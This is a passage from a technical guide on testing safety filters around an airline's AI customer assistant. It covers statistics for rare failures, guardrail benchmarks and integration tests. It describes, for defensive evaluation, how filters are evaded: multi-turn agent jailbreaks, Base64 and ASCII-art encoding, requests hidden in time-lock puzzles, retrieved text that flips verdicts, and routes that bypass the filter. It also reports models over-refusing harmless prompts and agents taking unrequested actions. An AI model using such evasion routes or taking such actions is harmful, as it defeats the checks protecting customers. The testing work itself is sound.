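False positives can also add up to more than separate tests of the safeguards would suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model, and set the thresholds of four of them so that each blocked 1 percent of a collection of general instructions. Based on the safeguards' separate results, the stack should have refused 60 percent of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83 percent, possibly because some safeguards alter the prompt, so the next one receives different text than it did when tested alone. The airline therefore has to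 test the whole stack to find out how many passengers it will turn away.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the airline runs 300 test conversations and the assistant makes no wrong refunds. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the assistant fails with probability *p* in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

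(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that emergency medicine researchers have recommended it for events too rare to appear in a study. For the airline, 300 clean tests give an upper bound of about 1 percent, which would still allow 10,000 failures in a million conversations. The airline needs about 3,000 clean tests to lower the bound to 0.1 percent.

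A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent. If the team then fixed the fault and reran the same 300 conversations until they all passed, it would have fitted the system to those cases, so it would need new conversations before it could apply the rule of three.

A widely available piece of advice gets this calculation wrong. In a guest text in AI Verify Foundation's report on Singapore's 2025 testing pilot, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the company Guardrails AI, writes that catching a 0.01 percent failure with 99.99 percent confidence takes approximately 10,000 prompts per risk category. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 independent prompts is

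1 − 0.9999^10,000 = 63 percent.

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts on average has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000 prompts. A tester needs about 30,000 prompts to be 95 percent confident of seeing it at least once, and about 92,000 to be 99.99 percent confident. The correction strengthens Mohiuddin's main point that testers cannot find rare failures by brute force. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases, enough to rule out failure rates of around 1 percent if every test passed.

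Kaur (2026), who works at the research arm of a security vendor, argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that clean results are still good evidence about common failures. Suppose the airline wants to know whether its failure rate is 1 percent or 0.5 percent. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it should make the airline considerably more confident in that rate. If the choice is between 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the same clean run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

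A system with several requirements needs more tests for each one. If the airline sets a 95 percent bound for each of five kinds of failure, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 25 percent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to divide the permitted chance of error among the requirements. With 1 percent for each of the five, the bound after n tests without a failure becomes 4.6/n, so a bound of 0.1 percent requires about 4,600 such tests per requirement.

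All these bounds apply only to messages like the ones in the test. Suppose 2 percent of passengers ask about visas, the assistant always answers them wrongly, and the test set contains no visa questions. The airline could pass 3,000 tests, calculate an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate, and then have a live failure rate of at least 2 percent. Another 30,000 tests from the same source would not help.

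Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found the attack prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. A clean result on such prompts therefore gives the airline little information about how the assistant handles ordinary passengers. The difference is not a fault in itself, since attack prompts should differ from ordinary messages. Kaur notes that the comparison does not show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks.

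### Comparing two versions

The airline will often want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. Suppose the old version answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new version answers 920. If each version had received its own random set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary from one sample of questions to another, would be

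√(0.90 × 0.10/1,000 + 0.92 × 0.08/1,000) = 1.28 percentage points.

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.5 to +4.5 points, so the new version might be worse.

But if both versions answered the same questions, the airline can compare them question by question. Say the new version got 35 questions right that the old one got wrong, and got 15 wrong that the old one got right. Only those 50 questions distinguish the versions, and the standard error becomes

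√((0.050 − 0.020²)/1,000) = 0.70 percentage points.

With the same number of tests, the interval now runs from +0.6 to +3.4 points, which is fairly good evidence of an improvement. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison whenever two models have answered the same questions. It works because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so most of the luck in choosing the questions cancels out. The comparison also gives the airline a list of the 15 new errors. If one of them is a refund to the wrong passenger, the airline may reasonably reject the new version despite its better score.

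### Similar and repeated questions

A set of 1,000 questions may contain much less information than its size suggests. Suppose the airline's testers write 100 questions and have a language model reword each one ten times. If the assistant has the wrong rule for late flights, it will probably fail most of the ten versions of that question. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect,

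1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. At a correlation of 0.1 the design effect is 1.9, so the 1,000 questions are worth about 526 independent ones. At 0.5 they are worth about 182, and at 1 they are worth 100. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the grouping for a formal upper bound.

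On a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, the benchmark was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. Underestimating the standard error seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing that found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations were 40 to 60 percent too small.

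Repeating exactly the same question is also useful because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one run may fail where the next succeeds. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, notes that a model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), researchers ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and recorded whether it refused. A single run matched the majority result of the 20 for 92.5 percent of prompts, and the majority of three runs matched it for about 95 percent.

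Repeating each question reduces the randomness from the model's answers, but not the randomness from the choice of questions. In an example of Miller's, where the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, asking each one twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. Further repeats can bring the reduction to two thirds at most. An airline that can do 1,000 runs will usually learn more from 1,000 different questions than from 100 questions asked ten times. The exception is a fault that appears only occasionally on one important task, such as a second payment after a lost confirmation, because testers may have to repeat the task many times before they see the fault.

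### Theoretical limits of external filters

The calculations so far have taken the filter's error rates as given. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter with low error rates exists.

Their main theorem concerns input filters that run much faster than the model and have no access to its weights. They construct a model and a source of harmful prompts, and prove that no such filter can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones. The construction hides each harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long, predetermined amount of computation to solve. Only the model has enough time to solve the puzzle and uncover the request. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved, and that innocent users send a wide variety of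 prompts.

The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is realistic. The later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), notes that companies keep guard models small to limit cost and delay. The constructed model is much less realistic because it has a special mode in which it solves puzzles and obeys what it finds inside them. The 2025 paper acknowledges that this behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a weaker filter that is guaranteed to work on every model, but it gives no estimate of how often a filter will fail on the airline's model.

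A second theorem covers output filters and holds even for a filter with more computing power than the model. The researchers construct both the model and the measure of harm, so that the filter would need far too long to work out whether an answer is harmful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the filter in this theorem sees both the prompt and the answer, while the measure of harm uses only the answer. The filter therefore fails because it lacks computing time, and giving it more text would not help.

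Where harm is easy to recognise, as with a refund above the cap, Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter is easy to build. Their example of a difficult case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model's internals. This follows from their theorems as a claim about guarantees for every possible model, but it would be too strong as advice to the airline, because a filter without a guarantee may still stop most attacks. The theorems also don't cover probes, which read the model's activations, or a payment server that blocks large refunds whatever the model outputs.

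*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that a perfect guardrail is also impossible for agents that write and run programs, if a program's danger depends on what it does when it runs. A finite list of banned programs would not even stop all the dangerous ones. The airline avoids the problem by limiting the assistant to a few approved tools and not letting it run any programs of its own, even harmless ones.

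Because perfection isn't possible in general, *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* recommends stating a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and adversary it applies to. The airline might require that the assistant issue a wrong refund in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, for refund requests like last month's and with nobody attacking the system. About 3,000 tests drawn independently from such requests, with no wrong refunds, would support that claim with 95 percent confidence. They would not support it for conversations with attackers, because attackers choose their messages to make the assistant fail.

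## Benchmark studies of guardrails

Before the airline collects its own test messages, it can look up how well various guardrails did on existing benchmarks. A guardrail benchmark is a set of prompts, sometimes paired with answers, that people have labelled harmful or acceptable. The tester runs the guardrail on each item at a fixed threshold, compares its decisions with the labels, and calculates recall and the false positive rate. Some benchmarks also record delay and memory use, because a filter that takes ten seconds is too slow for a customer assistant, even if it is accurate.

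A benchmark can test a guardrail alone or together with the model it protects, and the same guardrail can score very differently in the two cases.

### The same filters around two models

Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail set-ups for security, efficiency and utility. They measured security by the pass-guardrail rate and the attack success rate, efficiency by the added delay and GPU memory use, and utility by the false positive rate on harmless prompts.

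The study used nine kinds of attack. Three came from existing collections: 1,000 jailbreaks from real use, 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, and 600 attacks that each spanned several messages. For the other six, programs used different methods to turn 100 harmful instructions into jailbreaks. The harmless prompts were 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound dangerous but aren't. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so an answer that gave an attacker partial help could count as a failed attack.

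The target models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from Meta, and Vicuna-13B, an older open model with weaker safety training. The table gives averages over the nine attacks for four guardrails that check inputs:

| Guardrail | Llama 3: past the guardrail | Llama 3: attack succeeds | Vicuna: past the guardrail | Vicuna: attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | – | 64.9% |
| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 22.7% | 80.2% | 50.6% |
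| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% | 59.6% | 34.3% |
| WildGuard | 35.2% | 14.3% | 35.2% | 18.5% |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 13.5% | 27.4% | 15.6% |

Llama Guard let 70.4 percent of attempts through to Llama 3. Of all attempts, 22.7 percent succeeded and 47.7 percent passed the filter but failed against the model. Blocking the other 29.6 percent lowered the success rate by only one percentage point, so it seems that Llama 3 would have refused nearly all of them. With Vicuna as the target, the same filter lowered the success rate by 14.3 points.

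Prompt Guard let through almost the same share of attempts with Llama 3 as with Vicuna, but twice as many succeeded against Vicuna. An airline that read only the pass-guardrail rates would think the two systems equally safe. If it looked only at the attack success rates, it might credit Prompt Guard with refusals that came from Llama 3, and be surprised if more attacks succeeded after it switched to another model.

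The pass-guardrail rate means something different for output filters, because Wang and colleagues count a failure only when the filter misses harmful content in an answer. In their results, the two rates are identical for every output filter. When Llama Guard checks outputs, both are 22.5 percent with Llama 3 and 50.3 percent with Vicuna, probably because Vicuna writes more harmful answers for it to miss. The target model's refusals therefore lower an output filter's pass-guardrail rate, which makes the filter look better than an input filter on this measure.

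The averages also hide large differences between attacks. GuardReasoner's average attack success rate of 13.5 percent is the lowest of any guardrail around Llama 3, but X-Teaming alone accounts for 10.2 of those 13.5 points. On the other eight attacks, GuardReasoner cut the average success rate from 15.2 percent to 3.7 percent. Its overall average therefore depends heavily on how many attacks like X-Teaming Wang and colleagues chose to include.

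X-Teaming is a multi-turn attack in which a group of AI agents works towards a harmful answer over several messages, planning the conversation and adapting to the replies. It succeeded against Llama 3 in 91 percent of attempts without a guardrail and in at least 91 percent with 11 of the 13 guardrails. Gradient Cuff, which examines the target model's internal calculations, lowered the success rate the most, to 64 percent, but the attack succeeded in 93 percent of attempts when the same guardrail was used with Vicuna. ActorAttack, which used a fixed set of multi-turn prompts, was easier to stop, succeeding in 22.7 percent of attempts without a guardrail and 10.7 percent when GuardReasoner checked the outputs.

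SmoothLLM, a guardrail that randomly changes characters in the prompt to disrupt attacks, raised ActorAttack's success rate from 22.7 to 89.3 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM mainly suits attacks that end in a string of gibberish. That would explain why it didn't help against ActorAttack, but not why the success rate rose so much. Testing whether a filter recognises harmful prompts would not reveal this problem, because the harm comes from what the filter does to the model's input.

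### Speed, false alarms and combined scores

GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, was among the slowest guardrails in the study and used the most memory. Most of the others added no more than half a second of delay. GuardReasoner also flagged a relatively large share of OR-Bench prompts when checking inputs. SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to look for harmful parts of a prompt, had the highest false positive rate on that benchmark, at 22.1 percent.

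Checking the answer as well as the prompt reduced these false alarms. WildGuard flagged more than 10 percent of OR-Bench when given only the prompts, and less than 5 percent when also given the answers. The answer can show that an alarming prompt, such as the one about the hunting rifle, was harmless.

Wang and colleagues also combine attack success, pass-guardrail rate, delay, memory and false positives into one score, rescaling each from 0 for the worst guardrail to 1 for the best. Prompt Guard scores highest because it is small and fast, even though it lets 59.7 percent of attempts through. GuardReasoner, when applied to inputs, comes last, below a perplexity filter that lets through 95.8 percent. A guardrail that does very little scores well on three of the five measures. By the same formula, having no guardrail would score roughly 0.67, higher than seven of the 13 guardrails. The airline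 should instead decide how much delay and how many false alarms it can accept, and compare only the guardrails within those limits.

### Newer guard models

The target models in that study, Vicuna and Llama 3, date from 2023 and 2024, so the attack success rates don't carry over to a model that an airline would rent today. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 more recent systems from 17 developers. Some are specialised guard models, and others are general language models instructed to act as filters. The researchers put no target model behind the filters, so their results measure only detection, and a filter gets credit for flagging even a jailbreak that would never have worked.

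| Task | System | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Harmful requests | Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 1.7% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% |
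| Prompt injection | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% |

The best specialised filters and the best general models detect about the same share of plainly worded harmful requests. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on speed. Qwen3Guard takes 0.19 seconds and gpt-oss-120b takes 0.72. The measured false positive rate of 0.0 percent comes from only 300 harmless prompts, so by the rule of three, the true rate on similar messages could be as high as 1 percent.

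The results for jailbreaks are much worse. Every specialised jailbreak detector wrongly flagged, on average, more than 25 percent of harmless prompts written in the form of a jailbreak, such as a request for a cake recipe encoded in Base64. Waibl and colleagues label such a prompt harmless because they are measuring whether a filter recognises harmful intent. An airline might want to block it anyway, since few honest passengers write in Base64, and under that policy many of Lakera Guard's false positives would count as correct. Part of the 81.9 percent therefore depends on how the prompts were labelled. The detectors still can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one in the same form, which matters to a company whose customers have reasons to write role-play or code.

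Within a family of general models, newer or larger versions mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4 percent of the harmless prompts and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 25.6 percent, but both caught about 77 percent of the jailbreaks. The median system caught 11.6 percent of the prompts that spell out words as pictures made of characters, and 17 of the 19 systems caught fewer than half.

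Size does not reliably predict how well open guard models perform. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents a new guard model and compares it with others on the same tests, where the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard ranks above Meta's 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. A familiar name is not a reliable guide either. In *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guard models, Llama Guard 2 blocked safe content much more often than it missed unsafe content, whereas the original Llama Guard let most attacks through in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different prompts, so the difference could come from the model version or the test.

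### Harmless questions, other languages and custom policies

The harmless prompts in *BELLS-O* are clearly harmless, but many real ones are harder to recognize as harmless. XSTest, an older benchmark, collects harmless questions that contain alarming words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) quotes one in which a student asks how not to "bomb" a test at school. A filter can have a false positive rate near zero on ordinary questions and still block these, so the airline should look for results on both kinds.

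The target model also refuses some harmless requests, in addition to those the filter blocks. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured 21 language models without external guardrails and found that they refused between 0.26 and 40.70 percent of harmless OR-Bench prompts. A model's rate of false refusals had almost no correlation (−0.03) with its rate of compliance with harmful requests. Models that refused more harmless requests were therefore no more likely to refuse harmful ones, so the airline doesn't have to accept a high rate of false refusals to get a safe model. Its count of passengers who get no answer has to include the model's refusals as well as the filter's.

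Evidence on other languages is thinner. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama Guard let through 95.2 percent of the Bengali prompts, WildGuard 79.7 percent, GuardReasoner 34.9 percent and Prompt Guard all of them. WildGuard had let through only 3.3 percent of the jailbreaks from real use. Language probably explains much of this gap, but the two sets also contain different requests, and separating the causes would require testing the same prompts in both languages. Even with Prompt Guard, which missed every Bengali attack, only 4.4 percent succeeded against Llama 3, compared with 25.4 percent against Vicuna. Some newer guard models, such as NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard, cover several languages, but an airline with Bengali-speaking passengers would still need to test one in Bengali.

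Most of these results concern general harms such as violence and cybercrime, but the airline also has rules that no public benchmark contains. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes another NVIDIA model, Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, that accepts a policy written by the user. A high score on general harms doesn't show that such a model can apply a rule such as "Flag any promise about visas that the documents do not support". *SafePyramid* (2026) is a benchmark that tests this ability separately, using guardrails that receive their policy along with the text, and *UniGuard* (2026) includes cases in which the right verdict depends on a user-defined policy. The airline could run a similar test on a small scale by reversing one rule in its policy and checking that the filter's verdicts change with it.

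### What retrieved documents do to a filter

The airline's assistant adds passages from policy documents to each question, but guardrail benchmarks usually contain only the questions. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the added text changes a guardrail's verdict. It covered five guardrails: three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models instructed to act as guardrails.

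In one study, researchers took 6,795 harmful questions from public benchmarks and used a keyword search to find five relevant Wikipedia passages for each. Each guardrail then classified the question alone and together with the passages. Since an encyclopedia article doesn't make a harmful request less harmful, the verdict should have stayed the same. The researchers called any change a flip.

On average, 10.9 percent of the verdicts on questions flipped, and the rate ranged from 3 percent to 24 percent for Llama Guard 4. About 72 percent of the flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The researchers also had eight language models answer the questions and had the guardrails judge the 54,179 answers. Of these verdicts, 8.4 percent flipped, and when the researchers labelled 150 of the flips by hand, 64 percent were for the worse. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable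 guardrail on questions but the least stable on answers.

A single passage caused many of the flips, and adding more passages caused few more. Randomly chosen passages also caused flips, though often fewer. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions, about 14 percent of the input verdicts flipped, but on average two thirds of these flips corrected a false alarm. Both results are consistent with harmless text pushing a guardrail towards the verdict "safe". For the airline, this would be like raising the threshold without anyone deciding to, since the filter would flag fewer innocent passengers and miss more attacks.

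Two attempts to fix the problem had little effect. Letting the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer reduced the flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. Instructing the guardrails to ignore the passages reduced flips in most cases, but for four of the five input guardrails, a larger share of the remaining flips were for the worse.

The flip rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a filter that flags everything would never flip. The study also covers only five guardrails and one collection of documents, so the rates could differ with an airline's fare rules. The airline can avoid the problem for typed messages by sending them to the input filter without the documents. It would then need a second call to check the documents for hidden instructions.

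### Confidence scores and thresholds

Many filters return a probability, and the airline might want to block messages above 90 percent and send those between 50 and 90 percent to an employee. This makes sense only if the filter is well calibrated, which means that verdicts it gives with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. Testers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort the verdicts into bands by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

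ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where *n_b* is the number of verdicts in band *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a filter gives 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 95 percent, of which 91 percent are right, and 200 with an average confidence of 70 percent, of which 60 percent are right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 percentage points.

Accurate filters can have unreliable confidence scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds this for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, which were among the best classifiers in its tests. It also counts wrong verdicts given with more than 90 percent confidence. These errors matter most to the airline because, under its plan, no employee would review them.

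*UniGuard* describes temperature scaling, a simple way to correct a filter's probabilities. The builder divides the filter's raw scores by a number *T*, chosen on a separate set of examples. If a message's raw score for "harmful" exceeds its score for "safe" by 4, the filter reports a 98 percent probability of harm without scaling and 88 percent with *T* = 2. When there are only two possible verdicts, scaling doesn't change how the filter ranks messages by probability of harm, so it makes the probabilities more accurate but doesn't help the filter catch more harmful messages at a given false positive rate.

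Some filters give scores too extreme for operators to choose a useful threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guard models for images and text. One gives its verdict directly, and temperature scaling cut its calibration error from 4.3 to 1.5 percent. The other reasons first, and 99.8 percent of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. With false positives limited to 1 percent, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall. Such a guard could do well in a benchmark at its default setting but be useless to an airline that needs fewer false positives.

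Default settings can distort comparisons in other ways. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, note that people often leave a classifier's threshold at 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. Their guide is about classifiers that grade answers, but the same habit would distort a comparison of guardrails, which is fair only at equal false positive rates. Qwen3Guard can also label a message "controversial", which the strict setting in *BELLS-O* counts as harmful. The benchmark leaves out borderline content, so it cannot measure the false alarms that a strict setting would probably cause there.

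### Why the winner may not be the best filter for the airline

Benchmark results depend on the accuracy of the labels. Two people reviewed 128 training labels for *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026). One agreed with all of them and the other with 127. This is reassuring, but they were checking existing labels, and people may accept a label they are shown even if they would not have chosen it themselves. Small labelling errors matter when the leading systems have similar scores. If 2 percent of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect filter scores 98 percent and can lose to one that shares the labellers' mistakes. In *BELLS-O*, the three leading systems on harmful requests are within 2 percentage points of one another in recall, with no significant difference between them.

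A filter can also score well because its developer trained it on the test questions. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* attaches a warning about leaked evaluation data to two scores of one NVIDIA guard. Waibl and colleagues encountered a less obvious version of this problem. In their first run, the small general model Ministral 3B had the highest recall, about 97 percent. The researchers had generated 380 of the harmful prompts with a modified version of another model from Ministral's developer, Mistral. After they had a different model reword those prompts, Ministral's recall fell to 94 percent, and no other system's result changed much. They suspect that Ministral had recognised the style of a related model. This is plausible but not certain, because they didn't test for such a style directly.

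Finally, a benchmark's mix of cases rarely resembles live traffic. *BELLS-O* has the same number of prompts for each of its 11 kinds of harm, from biological weapons to hate speech, and only 300 of its 1,400 requests are harmless, while nearly all of the airline's messages will be harmless. Suppose a filter flags 0.5 percent of ordinary questions and 12 percent of harmless questions that mention weapons or drugs. If 1 percent of passengers' harmless questions mention weapons or drugs, the filter flags about 0.6 percent of all harmless questions. If 20 percent do, for example on a route popular with hunters, it flags 2.8 percent. The airline can use public benchmarks to choose three or four candidates, but it should test them all on its own past messages before picking one.

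## Tests of the assembled system's functions

After picking a filter, the airline can connect it to the model, the search index, the booking system and the payment server, and test whether the assembled assistant does its job. The tests come from the specification, which might include the line "The assistant refunds meals of up to $100 after a delay of more than three hours, and pays each claim once". Engineers have to turn this line into cases that either pass or fail, and they usually do so at four levels.

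A component test checks one part of the system on its own. For example, the code that enforces the cap should accept $100.00 and reject $100.01, −$60 and "sixty dollars". *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* recommends testing rules with invalid inputs and with values exactly on the boundary.

An integration test checks whether two parts work together. If the model writes amounts in dollars and the payment server expects cents, both can pass their own tests, yet a passenger owed $60 gets 60 cents. An end-to-end test checks the whole path from the passenger's message to the payment record and the answer. It runs on a copy of the system with invented passengers and no real money.

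A regression test repeats old cases after a change, such as a new model, an edited instruction or a different threshold. The airline should add every failure it finds to these cases, so that the wrong answer about the 30 days can't come back unnoticed. The cases have to stay out of the assistant's instructions. In December 2025, the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed one agent's results because the worked examples given to the agent included cases from the test.

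### Eight tests for the airline's assistant

| Test | Set-up | The test passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Refund recorded once | A passenger claims $60 for a meal. The payment server pays, then drops its confirmation | The ledger shows one payment of $60, and the answer agrees with it |
| Refund cap | Two valid claims, for $100.00 and $100.01 | The server pays the first, and an employee receives the second |
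| Other people's bookings | A logged-in passenger supplies a stranger's booking reference | No detail of the stranger's trip reaches the model |
| Output format | 200 differently worded refund requests | Every tool call has a valid booking number, a numeric amount and a currency |
| Current policy | The document store holds the old 30-day rule and the new 14-day rule | The answer gives 14 days |
| Partial cancellation | A passenger cancels her outbound flight and keeps the return | The reservation still contains the return flight |
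| Handover | A passenger disputes a decision and asks for a person | An employee receives the conversation and the claim, and the assistant stops acting on it |
| Complete log | Any of the runs above | A reader can reconstruct the documents, check results, model version and tool calls from the log alone |

The third test fails if the stranger's details reach the model, even if the answer leaves them out, because they could turn up in a later answer. Testers should also run the handover test at three in the morning, when there may be nobody on duty to receive the handover. In the log test, someone who did not watch the run should read the log, since anyone who did will fill the gaps from memory.

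### Grading the records and the steps

Most of these tests check the records as well as the agent's own account of what it did. Agent benchmarks work similarly. According to *Divergent Paths* (2026), a τ²-bench run succeeds if the final database and the required messages to the customer match the specification.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 agent tasks covering retail, travel, insurance and internal support. A run passes only if it meets every condition, so an agent fails if it makes the correct change but also an extra one. A monitor looking for error messages would have missed the many failed runs that ended normally after valid tool calls. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, a banking benchmark from a company that sells customer-service agents, gives another example of an unrequested action, in which an agent correctly orders a replacement card but also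 files a fraud dispute.

Checking only the final database can miss a bad step, though. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. If an agent pays a $60 bill from it and later refunds bring the balance back up, the closing balance is fine even though the agent broke the rule. The benchmark therefore passes a run only if the agent achieves the requested result, follows the rules along the way and doesn't change records it must leave alone. Qwen3.8-27B achieved the requested result in 42.0 percent of runs but passed all three checks in only 32.7 percent, so more than a fifth of its apparent successes were invalid.

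For the airline, the clearest case is the assistant reading a stranger's booking. This changes nothing in the database, so testers can detect it only from a record of the steps. But the tests shouldn't require one fixed sequence, since it makes no difference whether the assistant looks up the policy or the booking first. Zhao and colleagues test conditions such as "approval came before payment" and accept any sequence that meets them.

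Testers also have to check their own answer keys. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Sierra has since corrected many tasks in the benchmark.

### Tests that only a guarded system needs

An ordinary test suite can miss a route that reaches the model without passing through the filter. The airline's website might send every message through the filter while the phone app, built by another team, calls the model directly. Retries, fallback models, model calls inside tools and the staff's own console might also bypass it. Testers can configure the filter to block a harmless nonsense phrase and then send that phrase by every route they can find. They can also compare counts. If the model ran 10,000 times and the log contains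 filter verdicts for 9,940 of those runs, 60 runs bypassed the filter. Giving the model's access key only to the server that runs the filter is more reliable, because a forgotten route then produces an error instead of an unchecked answer.

Testers check a timeout by making the filter respond late, return nonsense or not respond at all. If the airline has decided to hold refunds during an outage but keep answering questions about gates, testers need to check both behaviors. They also need to test a slow filter separately, because the system may keep waiting for it without ever treating the delay as an outage.

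Redaction can break a tool call. For example, a filter that masks every run of 13 to 19 digits as a possible card number will also mask airline ticket numbers, which have 13 digits, and the booking tool will receive asterisks instead. Testers should send one message with a ticket number, one with a card number and one with both, and check that the tool receives the ticket number but not the card number.

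Blocking an answer partway through can leave an action half finished. Suppose the assistant has paid a claim but hasn't yet marked it as paid when the output check blocks the answer. The passenger sees an apology, assumes her claim failed and submits it again. Testers can trigger a block at each point in this sequence and check that the payment and the claim record match. They should also ask the assistant what happened to the claim, because it may have no record of the payment.

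### Lost replies and misleading replies

Fault injection means causing failures on purpose to see how a system copes. The preprint *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) applies it to agents' tool calls, with ten kinds of fault, such as a crash immediately after an outside system has made a change. The experiment reused 96 recorded model responses so that every version of the agent software handled the same requests, and a separate record tracked what the outside system did.

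In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, each of three simpler versions repeated the action 117 times. The full version, which gives every action a unique identifier (such as a refund number), never repeated an action.

After a crash, the full version also queries the outside system to check whether the change went through. When Xu removed this query, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials with a crash after the change, the software couldn't determine whether the action had happened. An airline that used unique refund numbers without this query wouldn't pay a passenger twice, but after such a crash it couldn't tell her whether she had been paid.

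In a second experiment, the reply was lost or late, and the simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. The other 34 trials all involved an operation that the outside system performs only from a particular starting state. The airline could add the same safeguard by having the payment server pay a claim only while its status is "open".

Xu wrote both the agent software and the simulated outside system, and all the trials come from 24 constructed cases, so the percentages won't carry over to a real payment provider. The experiment does show that preventing duplicates and finding out what happened are separate functions that need separate tests.

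Two studies reached different results on how well models cope with faults. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults such as failed logins and interface errors with a probability of 20 percent, and most of their 15 models did nearly as well as without them. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, recorded the replies of real tools and replayed them with one of 12 kinds of fault, including values a week out of date. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the worst passed 77, and the agents usually failed by confidently using wrong data. The studies used different tasks, but the kind of fault probably explains part of the difference, because a model can try again after an error message but can't tell an outdated fare from a current one by looking at it.

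The airline should inject both kinds. It could use its own incident records to make the mix realistic, much as *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) based its faults on incidents from 1,774 repositories of software that connects models to tools. Replaying recorded replies, as Mazumder and Lia do, also lets the testers repeat an identical fault after fixing the problem.

### When the system repairs its own answers

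If the system sends rejected answers back to the model for rewriting, testers need to check that this loop ends. They can make the output check reject everything and confirm that the assistant hands the conversation to an employee after, say, three attempts. The payment ledger should show no new refunds from those attempts.

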